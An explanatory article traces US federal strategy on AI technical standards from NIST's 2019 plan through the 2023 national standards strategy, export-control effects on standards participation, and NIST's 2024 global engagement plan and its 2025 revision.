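# US federal strategy for AI standards, from the 2019 plan to the 2024 global plan

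## How technical standards are made in the United States

Between 2019 and 2024, the United States government published three documents about its role in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Department of Commerce with no power to regulate, published *U.S. Leadership in AI* in 2019. The White House published its *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* in May 2023, and NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* in July 2024. Private organizations write most of the standards that American companies and agencies use, so the government has to decide where to send its experts and what they should ask for. NIST warned in 2019 that AI standards written without enough American involvement could put US companies and agencies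 at a disadvantage.

### What a technical standard is

In both plans, NIST takes its definition of a standard from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. Under Guide 2, a standard is a document that people have agreed on by consensus and that a recognized body has approved. It sets out "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" that many users can apply again and again, with the aim of achieving the best possible order in its setting. Consensus here means general agreement and does not require unanimity. The word "standard" also has an older meaning, a physical reference such as a weight or a material sample. NIST maintains those too, but the AI plans cover only documents.

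Unlike a regulation, which a public authority issues under a law, a standard is not binding on its own. Companies follow standards because they are useful or because customers expect it. A standard becomes compulsory only when a legislator or regulator writes it into a rule, or a buyer writes it into a contract. The EU's "harmonized" standards fall somewhere in between. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop them for the AI Act. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but it may comply another way. As NIST notes, the European Court of Justice held in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law.

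Frameworks are harder to tell apart from standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that helps organizations manage the risks AI poses to individuals, society and the organizations themselves. NIST wrote it in an open process with companies and public bodies, much as a standards committee would have, but issued it on its own authority. ISO/IEC 23894, a standard that also gives guidance on AI risk, went through an international ballot. The two kinds of document can coexist, and NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match parts of its framework to parts of other texts. In the 2024 plan, NIST describes international consensus standards as generally more durable and more acceptable abroad than a collection of frameworks joined by crosswalks, but notes that they usually take much longer to develop.

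Standards can also be horizontal, applying across sectors, or vertical, applying to one sector such as health care or transport. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, is writing vertical AI standards for aircraft and road vehicles, while the main ISO and IEC committee on AI works mostly on horizontal ones. The committees appoint liaisons to each other to agree on the boundaries between their work and to keep the horizontal standards usable in particular industries.

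NIST describes AI standards as having a "trailing edge" function, meaning that they tend to come after a technology has begun to spread. AI systems mostly function without agreed standards, whereas in telecommunications a standard often has to come before the product because telephones and networks cannot work together without agreed interfaces. As a result, AI standards deal mainly with vocabulary, how organizations govern their systems, and ways of measuring those systems that allow comparison.

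### Who does what

Experts from companies, universities, government agencies and consumer groups draft technical standards through standards developing organizations (SDOs). SDOs are usually private and provide the committees, procedures and ballots the experts use to agree on a text. Hundreds are based in the United States, and most do not work on AI.

ISO and IEC are SDOs whose members are national bodies, one for each country. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), their joint committee for information technology, it created the AI subcommittee, SC 42, by resolution at its 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. IEEE, an engineers' association, lets individuals and organizations join its standards work directly. It began a series of projects on ethics in AI in 2016. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, writes AI standards mainly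 for telecommunications networks.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, represents the United States in ISO and IEC. It coordinates and accredits American SDOs and leaves the drafting to them. It also maintains the United States Standards Strategy, which describes how the country develops and uses standards. The strategy dates from 2005, and ANSI updates it every five years. ANSI also serves as the secretariat of SC 42, whose chair, Wael William Diab, is American.

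The United States runs the secretariat but does not control the outcome. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the subcommittee asked for a second ballot on guidance for "lightweight" AI systems over an American objection, the only one noted against that resolution. By June 2026 the project had become a committee draft, according to ISO's list of SC 42's work.

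NIST, the national measurement institute, contributes mainly through research, developing test methods and data that committees can later turn into standards. For example, it designed tests for emergency-response robots so that buyers could compare machines, then took the tests to the SDO ASTM International for standardization. Since 1992 it has also run the Text Retrieval Conference, which gives researchers common data for evaluating search methods. More than 250 groups have taken part.

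Other federal agencies tell standards committees what they need from a standard and lend technical staff to help write it. Once the standard is written, they may cite it in a regulation or require it in a purchase. Within the committees, they are one participant among many. Some other governments have a much larger role. NIST observes that they may direct that a particular standard be written, pay for the national delegation or host the meetings.

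### The legal basis

Congress put this division of labor into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which took effect in 1996. Under the Act, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards (standards from an open process that ends in general agreement) instead of standards the government writes itself, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. Agencies must also consult the bodies that write voluntary consensus standards, and take part in their work when that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency that chooses its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management.

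OMB tells agencies how to carry this out in its Circular A-119. NIST reproduces the circular's three goals in the 2019 plan:

- to spare the government the cost of developing its own standards, and to reduce both the price of what it buys and the burden of complying with its regulations;
- to encourage standards that serve national needs, and with them long-term growth for US enterprises, efficiency, competition and trade;
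- to rely further on private expertise for cost-efficient goods and services.

The circular includes the condition "whenever practicable and appropriate" and lets each agency judge which standards work is worth its time. No central office assigns agencies to committees.

At the international level, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Otherwise, a country could keep out foreign goods without a tariff by requiring them to meet a national specification used nowhere else. The WTO counts a standard as international if it comes from a body that has standardization among its recognized activities and is open to all WTO members. The body doesn't have to be governmental, and the definition isn't limited to particular organizations, so a private SDO can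 qualify.

WTO members agreed in 2000 on six principles for how international standards bodies should work. Transparency means that outsiders can see work in progress and have time to comment. Openness concerns who may join. Impartiality and consensus, which form a single principle, rule out a process that favors one supplier or country. Effectiveness and relevance require that a standard meet a market or regulatory need. Coherence requires bodies to avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work. The last principle is a commitment to participation by low- and middle-income countries.

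Coherence in particular takes up committee time. At its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 considered a neighboring subcommittee's proposal for a standard on testing machine learning systems. SC 42 found the proposal overlapped heavily with a text the two groups were already developing, and asked that the new project not go ahead.

### From research to certification

Pre-standardization research builds the technical knowledge that a standard needs. It includes experiments and pilot studies, and often guidelines or technical reports that describe a subject without setting requirements. A committee that starts writing a standard too early may lock in a poor method, but if it waits too long, the leading companies may have already built around their own solutions. A technical report partly solves this problem because a committee can finish it faster, though it usually reflects less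 thorough agreement.

Formal work begins with a proposal, which the national bodies vote on. In April 2024 SC 42 asked for an eight-week ballot on a proposed standard for measuring how well AI performs tasks such as classification. The proposed standard had one Chinese and one American editor. If a proposal passes, a working group writes drafts and the text moves through numbered stages. The examples below show where ISO placed several SC 42 projects in June 2026.

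| Stage | What happens | SC 42 example, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, preparation | A working group writes the text | 25870, data for reporting AI incidents |
| 30, committee draft | Members of the subcommittee comment | 23282, evaluating language-processing systems |
| 40, enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on a near-complete draft | 4213, measuring performance in classification and similar tasks |
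| 50, approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 42105, human oversight |
| 60, publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | 42005, impact assessment |
| 90, review | Members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it | TS 4213, the 2022 document on classification performance |

The project with the two editors is the one at stage 40, a little over two years after the request for a ballot. Others have fallen well behind schedule. In April 2024, SC 42 planned to publish ISO/IEC 23282 by October 2025, but it was still a committee draft eight months after that date.

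After a standard is published, getting people to use it takes a separate effort. National and regional bodies may adopt it as their own standard. Companies may need data sets, benchmarks, sample implementations or plain guidance before they can apply it. It is hard to establish how widely they do so because most SDOs do not track the effects of their standards, according to NIST, and counts of downloads or sales are only a loose proxy for use.

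Conformity assessment means checking, by testing, audit or certification, that a product or organization meets a standard. It comes late because assessors need an agreed practice to check against. It also creates a need for further standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the management system through which an organization governs its AI. An auditor can certify a company against it, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifying bodies. ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft in June 2024 and had been published by June 2026.

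### ISO/IEC 22989, a worked example

The standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, shows how long this process takes. SC 42 had a first working draft by its second meeting, in California in October 2018. At one point the draft contained five definitions of "artificial intelligence", which the working group replaced with a single one at the Dublin meeting in April 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. That August, NIST listed the project as a working draft in an appendix to the 2019 plan. Another appendix gives the definition from the third draft, which described AI as the capability of a system to acquire, process and apply knowledge. The final text instead defines AI as a field of research and development, and a separate entry defines an AI system.

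ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* in July 2022, nearly four years after the first draft. In April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make it free, and ISO now lists its price as zero. It became a European standard in June 2023, and BSI, the British standards body, issued the same text under the same title that year.

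By then part of the vocabulary was out of date. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months after the vocabulary was published, and people who wrote policy or other standards needed agreed terms for generative AI, systems that produce new text, images or other content. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 took up an amendment and in April 2024 gave it a 36-month timetable, with publication due on 26 October 2026. In June 2024 the amendment was still at the opening stage, as an approved work item. In the 2024 plan, NIST listed terminology among the most urgent topics for standardization and named generative models, fine-tuning, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and model openness as areas that lacked terms.

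National bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft *Amendment 1: Generative AI* (2025) between 25 August and 17 November 2025. Its entries include "large language model", "prompt" and "token". A "foundation model" is one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks, and it need not involve generative AI. The draft adds a short passage on AI alignment, which it describes as the effort to keep a system's use and outcomes in line with human values and expectations. A separate project, part of a series on testing, covers red-teaming.

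The amendment was ahead of schedule when its vote began, two months before the date SC 42 had set for the earlier committee stage. In June 2026, seven months after the vote closed, ISO still listed the amendment as under development at stage 40.60, which marks the close of that vote. The catalogue entry for the European edition gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. SC 42 has also registered a second amendment to the same standard and begun a companion part on terms for health care.

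## The 2019 federal plan and the 2023 national strategy

### How NIST wrote the 2019 plan

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed federal agencies to keep the United States ahead in AI. The order gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. The plan had to set out the government's priority needs, identify the standards bodies that agencies should join to build American technical leadership, and describe the country's opportunities and obstacles.

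NIST asked the public for information at the start of May and received 97 comments. More than 400 people attended a workshop on 30 May, about half of them online. More than 40 organizations commented on a draft released on 2 July, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August, a day before the deadline.

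The plan only partly meets the order's request to identify standards bodies. An appendix lists many of them with their projects, but NIST recommended none, reasoning that federal policy lets each agency choose according to its own needs and that new initiatives keep appearing in such a fast-moving field. NIST instead gave agencies criteria for choosing. It advised them to favor work that is open, consensus-based and relevant worldwide, and to prefer performance-based standards, which state the required result but leave the method open, over standards that prescribe a method.

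### Nine areas and their maturity

NIST divided the field into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness covers accuracy, explainability, resilience, reliability, objectivity, security, and safety. Safety is also a separate area, and NIST says the areas overlap.

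A table in the plan marks whether each area had standards "available", "being developed" or both. Work was under way in all nine. Eight also had approved standards available, and trustworthiness had none. (The plan's separate table of non-technical standards has the same gap for societal and ethical considerations.)

The table makes the field look more mature than it was. An area counted as "available" if it had some approved standards, even ones written for other technologies. NIST's example for risk management is an ISO/IEC standard on information security, and for networking it is a guide to wireless access in vehicles. Below the table, NIST says that safety, risk management and some aspects of trustworthiness were in "their formative stages" and would especially benefit from research first. Those are the areas most directly concerned with harm from AI. Committees were better placed to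 write standards on vocabulary, data or performance testing.

### Four levels of involvement, four recommendations

NIST ranked an agency's possible involvement in a standard at four levels: monitoring, participating, influencing and leading. The Department of Transportation, whose report on automated vehicles NIST cited as a model of an agency thinking about its needs, can serve as an example. To monitor, its staff would follow the drafts on automated driving. To participate, they would comment on the drafts and contribute material, perhaps as observers on the committee. To influence the standard, they would build relationships with the carmakers and foreign experts involved and argue the department's case to them, in meetings and informally. To lead, someone from the department would edit the standard, convene the group that writes it, or sit on the board of the standards development organization.

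All four levels require qualified people, so NIST advised agencies to start with less demanding steps. An agency should first work out how it wants to use AI, then look for existing standards and use them if they fit. It should help draft new standards only where there is a gap.

The plan closes with four recommendations for the government as a whole:

- Improve knowledge, leadership and coordination on AI standards across agencies, with a designated coordinator and a career path for staff who do standards work.
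- Fund and carry out research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and data sets for measuring it.
- Expand partnerships with the private sector, take part in more standards work at an early stage, and support benchmarks and testbeds.
- Promote American priorities abroad, exchange information with like-minded countries and track what foreign governments are doing.

NIST suggested lead agencies for some of these tasks, such as the Department of Commerce and the Office of Personnel Management for the career path, and the Departments of Commerce, State and Justice for tracking foreign strategies. For the others, it asked all agencies with an interest in AI to consider what they could contribute. The plan provided no funding and set no deadlines.

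### What came of the 2019 plan

Congress later asked for an account of progress, and NIST delivered *A Report to Congress* on 1 March 2022. It shows that the administrative recommendations had advanced fastest. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy between agencies, had created the post of AI standards coordinator and chosen Elham Tabassi of NIST for it. An interagency working group on AI standards followed in April 2021.

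The coordinator sent agencies a questionnaire. Nearly all replied that AI mattered to their operations or missions, but their direct participation in AI standards work was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources. The plan's weak point was that it called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" but provided no funding for it. The career path was also unfinished. Several agencies were reviewing options, and NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on a job category for AI specialists.

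NIST had begun research on explainability, bias and the evaluation of AI, which closely matched the second recommendation. But much of the other progress in the report is hard to credit to the plan. Under the fourth recommendation, NIST listed American support for the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States had adopted those principles before the plan came out, and the plan mentions them. Congress separately mandated the AI Risk Management Framework, probably NIST's best-known work on AI, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

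In November 2026 NIST updated the working group's charter, now titled *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Under the charter, NIST remains the federal coordinator, and the group must meet at least three times a year to share government positions on draft standards and encourage agencies to take part.

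### The 2023 strategy

The Biden administration announced its own strategy on 4 May 2023. The White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) covers eight technology areas: AI and machine learning, communications, semiconductors, biotechnology, positioning and timing services, digital identity and distributed ledgers, clean energy, and quantum information. A second list covers specific applications, such as automated transport and carbon capture. The 2019 plan remained the more detailed guide to AI, because the 2023 strategy has only a single entry on it, which states that AI development must be trustworthy and manage risk, and none of the proposed actions mentions it.

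The strategy has four objectives, divided into eight "lines of effort".

| Objective | Line of effort | Example of a proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1. Increase research funding | Let recipients of federal research grants count standards work as part of their projects |
| Investment | 2. Support standards on risk, security and resilience | Use the expertise of the national laboratories |
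| Participation | 3. Remove barriers for the private sector | Shorten visa waits for people attending priority meetings |
| Participation | 4. Improve communication between government and the private sector | Draw up joint roadmaps for particular technologies |
| Participation | 5. Strengthen the influence of the US government and like-minded nations | Take leadership posts on committees |
| Workforce | 6. Train people in standards work | Support a center of excellence run by non-federal bodies |
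| Integrity and inclusivity | 7. Cooperate more closely with allies | Exchange information with the EU on new standards |
| Integrity and inclusivity | 8. Broaden representation | Train standards professionals from emerging economies |

The investment objective depended on Congress for funding. The White House pointed to its fiscal year 2024 budget request, which included $210 billion for federal research and development of every kind, nearly $9 billion more than the year before. The strategy gives no amount for standards work or for the research that directly precedes it.

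### The diagnosis: competitors bending the rules

The White House justified these measures by arguing that "strategic competitors", including China, were using standards bodies to advance their military and industrial policies. It said China uses foreign investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals, and steers work toward the bodies where it has the most influence. It also said that companies acting as China's proxies promote prescriptive standards, regardless of technical merit, to entrench their position in the market.

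The strategy offers little support for these serious charges. It names no committee, vote or standard as an example, and says only that China "is seen as" using such pressure. It also cites no findings from a year-long study that NIST had announced in its 2022 report to Congress, which was to examine China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade, including the quality of its contributions.

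The White House had better evidence that the American presence was declining in some standards bodies. The United States held 10 percent fewer leadership positions in ISO in 2021 than in 2016. NIST's data on selected committees in 2019 showed American organizations leading participation in IEEE but far behind in the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. The White House saw signs of a turnaround in the election of an American as the Union's secretary-general, but that is little evidence of who edits drafts or runs committees at ISO. The figures also don't show why the number of leadership positions fell. Pressure from China is one possible explanation, but the strategy also acknowledges that American firms sometimes choose not to participate.

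The strategy describes support for research and international standards as part of a "modern industrial strategy", meaning deliberate government backing for industries it considers important. It also commits the government to keeping standards work "private sector-led" while playing an "active—but appropriate—role".

### How export controls emptied the room

Some of the barriers that the strategy promised to remove were the government's own work. Export controls are the best-documented case.

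In May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, which names organizations thought to threaten American security or foreign policy interests. American companies then needed a license to send Huawei and those affiliates most items covered by the export rules. The rules count technical information as an item, even when someone shares it in conversation. An engineer who explained a design to a standards committee could therefore be exporting it to every company represented at the meeting.

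The government tried several times to make an exception. A temporary license issued that May allowed work on 5G standards, but the bureau removed the provision in August, saying that existing rules were enough. In June 2020 it let companies share low-level technology with Huawei while helping to develop a standard in a "standards organization". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) reports that most commenters said companies were still unsure what they could do, because the exception covered Huawei but not the other organizations on the list. Checking for listed organizations was also difficult, because standards bodies generally do not identify participants' employers.

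In response, firms "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later wrote, and those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. A summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise attributes the firms' withdrawal to fear of accidentally breaking the rules (*Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*).

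The rule of September 2022 extended the exception to every organization on the Entity List and added software, as well as some technology for encryption. It also changed the test. Companies no longer had to establish whether a group counted as a standards organization; what mattered was whether they were releasing the material for a "standards-related activity". Three conditions applied:

- The material had to be low-level technology or software, or specifically for encryption.
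- The release had to be part of developing, adopting or applying a standard.
- The participants had to intend to publish the standard.

An American engineer could now present a qualifying test method, without a license, to a committee that included a listed company. The license requirement still applied if the engineer discussed something unrelated to the standard with that company.

The bureau judged that losing influence over standards endangered national security more than sharing low-level technology did. It also asked whether the exception was wide enough for other fields, including AI. The exception was too narrow in general, because the 2022 rule lifted the license requirement under only one section of the regulations, and the government had listed more than 400 organizations under other sections since June 2020. In July 2024 the bureau rewrote the exception again, concluding that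 this gap had continued to limit American involvement.

It is harder to say how much standards work the United States lost. Of the 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 came from associations and industry organizations and three from companies, and many of these commenters stood to gain from looser export controls. It is still plausible that the controls discouraged participation, since a company has good reason to keep quiet in a meeting if speaking risks breaking export law.

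### Reception and the 2024 roadmap

Because the US standards system is privately run, a government strategy was bound to raise the question of who would be in charge. In September 2023, NIST's *Request for Information on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards* (2023) said the strategy would "support and complement" private activities, including ANSI's own strategy. It also called for "a new and urgent level of coordination and effort". NIST asked the public 22 questions, on topics from research spending to how to make the United States a more attractive place for standards meetings.

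The answers, along with consultations and advice from a NIST advisory committee, shaped the White House's July 2024 implementation roadmap, *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. Contributors had asked for better coordination and "strong and sustained funding", among other things. The roadmap also assures readers that talks with friendly governments are not meant to encourage bloc voting or settle technical outcomes in advance. It says that if agencies pay for standards meetings, they will take care not to damage a system in which people with an idea deal directly with their peers.

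Under many of the roadmap's immediate actions, agencies are to track existing programs, list education grants and identify opportunities for future budgets, but only where this fits their missions and priorities. The longer-term actions depend on "budgetary resources". One of them is a database of which agencies take part in which standards committees, with each agency updating its own entries. The government was still planning a reliable record of its participation five years after NIST had proposed a coordinator to gather such information for AI.

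With help from the State Department and NIST, ANSI had updated its guidance on visas for standards meetings. The State Department had started a project to help other countries take part in standards work and adopt international standards. The White House also said a public-private partnership would set up a Standardization Center of Excellence to share information, train leaders and help prepare selected technologies for standardization.

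Both the 2019 plan and the 2023 strategy made research before standardization a priority, and this research continued after the administration that wrote the roadmap left office. In March 2026, NIST's *The AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides for a public webinar, still had a section on the agency's pre-standardization work on AI.

### From 2019 to 2023

The main reason for government involvement in standards changed between the two documents, although American leadership was a goal of both. NIST built the 2019 plan around "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI and mostly advised federal agencies on how to spend their own time. By 2023, the White House was also trying to change what companies, universities and allied governments did, and it treated standards as an area of competition with China.

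The change is clearest on industrial policy. In 2019 NIST warned that some governments used standards to support "domestic industrial and innovation policy", sometimes at the expense of an open market. In 2023 the White House made its own support for standards part of an industrial strategy. It would say that its approach is different because it supports research and participation and leaves technical decisions to committees. That distinction holds for most of the strategy's eight lines of effort, but it is weaker for the second and fifth, under which the White House claimed that government was "uniquely suited to lead" standards on national security and planned to seek more committee leadership posts for the United States and its partners.

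## The 2024 plan for global engagement and what became of it

### The order and the drafting

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the order set reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models and directed many agencies to write guidance. Section 11(b) made the Commerce Department responsible for a plan for "global engagement on promoting and developing AI standards", which was to draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the 2023 strategy. NIST said the plan might cover terminology, data handling, the verification and assurance of AI systems, and risk management.

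NIST wrote the plan with the State Department and other agencies. It asked for information in December 2023, received more than 65 comments on AI standards, and held listening sessions with companies, academics, civil society groups and foreign governments. On 29 April 2024 it published a draft, which drew 57 comments. NIST also discussed the draft with the consortium attached to its new AI Safety Institute, then issued the final version in July.

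NIST wrote its 2019 plan for federal agencies, but it addressed the 2024 plan to "U.S. stakeholders writ large", which includes companies, universities and civil society groups. It put the steps meant only for the government in separate boxes. The audience was broader because private organizations run the standards committees in the American system, so a plan for agencies would have left out most of the people who write standards. But NIST has no authority over those people, and nobody in particular is responsible for most of the general recommendations.

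### Four desired outcomes

NIST wanted engagement abroad to produce four outcomes:

- AI standards that are scientifically sound and that people around the world can obtain and adopt.
- Standards that reflect the needs and contributions of diverse stakeholders worldwide.
- A standards process that is open, transparent and driven by consensus.
- Stronger international relationships between experts, companies and governments.

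Serving people worldwide was the plan's aim furthest from engineering. Countries disagree about which social concerns a standard should reflect, so NIST proposed starting from agreements that governments had already made, particularly human rights instruments. The plan gives examples, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to ISO's guidance on social responsibility. It also commits the US government to protecting human rights "in all its activities", including standards work. The State Department, with NIST and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), had already written a guide to using the risk framework alongside international human rights commitments.

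NIST also gave a practical reason for looking beyond American interests. Most standards spread only if organizations choose to use them, and NIST argued that users must see a standard as favoring no country or technology before they will adopt it.

### Standards for conduct and measurement

Unlike telecommunications standards, AI standards mostly follow the technology. They deal largely with vocabulary, governance and measurement. NIST expected governance norms to improve ordinary practice and to help smaller companies, which may lack the staff to develop their own risk process.

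Many AI standards are also "sociotechnical", meaning they have to deal with people and institutions as well as machines. For example, the harm from a hiring system depends partly on what recruiters do with its scores, so a standard for assessing the system's impact has to account for their behavior.

These standards can also help governments turn the broad AI principles that the OECD and the G7 have agreed on into details a project manager can apply. Regulators in different countries can cite the same definitions and tests, which NIST calls regulatory interoperability. This makes it easier for a company to move between markets even where the laws differ.

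NIST left room for standards that work more like those in telecommunications, such as common data formats or plugins that run on any large language model. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step, have since made such standards more pressing. Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, described an AI Agent Standards Initiative that began in February 2026, when no consensus standards for agents existed. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI research, measurement and standards division, said the initiative's aims include removing barriers to interoperable agent protocols and researching how agents can prove their identity.

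### Which topics were ready

NIST sorted possible topics into three tiers, using four criteria:

- Experts and stakeholders agree that there is a well-defined need for an international standard.
- Participation from around the world would make the standard better, faster to write or more widely used.
- A standard would have much more effect if it came soon, for instance because other standards depend on it.
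- The underlying science exists, or researchers can develop it far enough.

The 2024 plan applied the criteria by judgment, without scores, and acknowledged that the field still needed a rigorous way to tell when a topic is ready for standardization.

| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardization | Terminology; measurement methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between developers, deployers and users; training data practices; incident response |
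| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy and other resource use by models; conformity assessment; data sets for testing |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; the design of human-AI teams; performance of AI hardware |

The criteria can lead to different priorities within a single topic, such as the origins of digital content. One way to show where a picture came from is to attach metadata, a record of who or what made it and how it was later edited. Another is to embed a watermark, a signal in the picture itself. Both methods address the same urgent need, since NIST cites "widespread and pressing concerns" about synthetic content, and both would benefit from international participation because pictures cross borders easily. They differ only in the state of the science. NIST judged that metadata might be mature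 enough, and standards work on it had begun. It wanted faster research on watermarking first, including on how well it works in different media. A committee can hardly require a watermark to survive editing until researchers can reliably test whether it does.

Conformity assessment had to wait because few AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001 were mature enough to audit against. In the meantime, NIST advised committees to write their standards so that assessors could later check compliance with them.

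Interpretability was further from being ready for standardization. NIST uses "explainability" for information about how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for helping people understand how to act on the output. Researchers had proposed many techniques for explaining decisions but had not established how useful each one was or for what purpose. NIST added that testing and transparency might bring similar benefits. If so, the case for an interpretability standard could weaken even as the science improves.

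The top tier is less settled than its name suggests. Under terminology, NIST treated the definition of red-teaming as urgent, but under measurement it listed red-teaming protocols among the methods that might need more work before anyone could standardize them. That list also included measures of whether a safeguard works and the best ways to test for safety risks. A reader who looked only at the tiers could conclude that the most important safety tests were ready. The "available" column in the 2019 plan tended to give the same impression.

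This gap explains why so many AI standards describe procedures. NIST still preferred performance-based standards, but these need an agreed way to measure the result. Until one exists, a committee can tell a company to identify its risks, assign responsibility for them and keep records. NIST considered such process standards especially important while the measurements were missing. They are a reasonable stopgap, though a company can follow every step and still release an unsafe system.

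### What NIST asked people to do

The recommended activities fall into three groups. For the federal steps in each, NIST suggested which agencies should lead.

| Group | Federal step | Suggested lead agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards work and research | Assign money and experts to priority projects | NIST, Department of Homeland Security, Food and Drug Administration |
| Standards work and research | Direct research toward the priority topics | National Science Foundation, Departments of Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services, National Institutes of Health, NIST |
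| Wider participation | Encourage recipients of federal research money to join standards work | National Science Foundation, NIST |
| Wider participation | Use foreign aid and diplomatic programs to train and support participants from partner countries | State Department, USAID, Trade and Development Agency, International Trade Administration |
| Global alignment | Agree on shared principles for AI standards with allies | State and Commerce Departments |
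| Global alignment | Bring standards into bilateral talks on AI policy and research, including partnerships of the AI Safety Institute | State Department, National Science Foundation, International Trade Administration |

NIST also advised everyone working directly on standards to share tools that help companies apply finished standards, and to ask potential users what they need from a standard. It warned against separate sets of rules for each industry. A committee writing standards for hospitals, for example, should build on the general AI standards where they apply.

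Most of the proposals for wider participation address a lack of knowledge or money. Many AI researchers know little about standards bodies, so NIST suggested taking a standards "roadshow" to the conferences they already attend. It also proposed translating important documents, finding ways to widen access to standards that are not free, and building an international network of experts with strong representation from low- and middle-income countries.

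On global alignment, NIST asked Americans to argue for open, consensus-based bodies and to prefer international standards to national or regional ones. It also wanted closer study of open-source software, whose developers often collaborate on AI and sometimes reach a working consensus without a standards committee.

The plan has the same weakness as the 2019 plan. NIST suggested lead agencies but provided no money for the work. The only firm deadline was for NIST to report to the President, within 180 days of publication, on the priority actions the government had taken.

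### The revocation and the 180-day report

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to revise or rescind policies stemming from Biden's order and called for an AI action plan within 180 days, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

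NIST's report fell due between those two orders. The catalogue entry for the plan dates from 26 July 2024, so the deadline was 22 January 2025. It is unclear whether NIST delivered anything. In the plan, NIST promised an account of actions already taken, but its catalogue entry describes an "implementation plan" for the following 180 days. NIST updated the entry in April 2026, and it still lists the implementation plan as forthcoming. A report to the President need not be public, so NIST may have sent one. But the order requiring it had been revoked by the due date, and the new administration had little reason to ask for it.

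The plan itself was easier to keep because its recommendations were voluntary and NIST could pursue most of them under its ordinary authority to take part in standards work. The AI Risk Management Framework was even easier to keep because NIST had published it nine months before Biden's order.

### The edition of April 2025

NIST issued a new edition of the plan on 29 April 2025, three months after the instruction to review policies made under the revoked order. NIST does not say why it made the changes, which it describes as "minor editorial updates", but the review is a likely reason.

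The abstract changed more than that phrase suggests. The 2024 version opened with the executive order, quoted its instructions and presented the plan as fulfilling them. The 2025 version leaves out the order and the promised implementation plan, and describes the document as the work of the Department of Commerce, in coordination with the State Department and other agencies. It still lists USAID among the agencies that contributed to the original draft, although the administration was by then dismantling the agency.

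Neither abstract mentions human rights, so they don't show whether the 2024 commitment survived. Removing a full box of text containing a US government pledge would be hard to describe as a "minor" change.

At least one sentence in the body may have changed between the July 2024 and 2025 editions. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane 2026), a report written for NIST, cites both editions and quotes a passage on the benefits of future standards. The July 2024 text lists innovation, trustworthiness and market acceptance, and the passage quoted in the report adds "widespread adoption of AI technology". If that wording comes from the 2025 edition, the revision brought the plan closer to the new administration's goal of getting more people to use American AI.

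### The AI Action Plan and the agencies

The administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 federal policy actions, of which NIST was to lead 31 and support 15 others, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026).

The Action Plan gives the State and Commerce Departments the lead in international bodies, as NIST had done for much of the diplomatic work in 2024. The departments are to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches to AI governance that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

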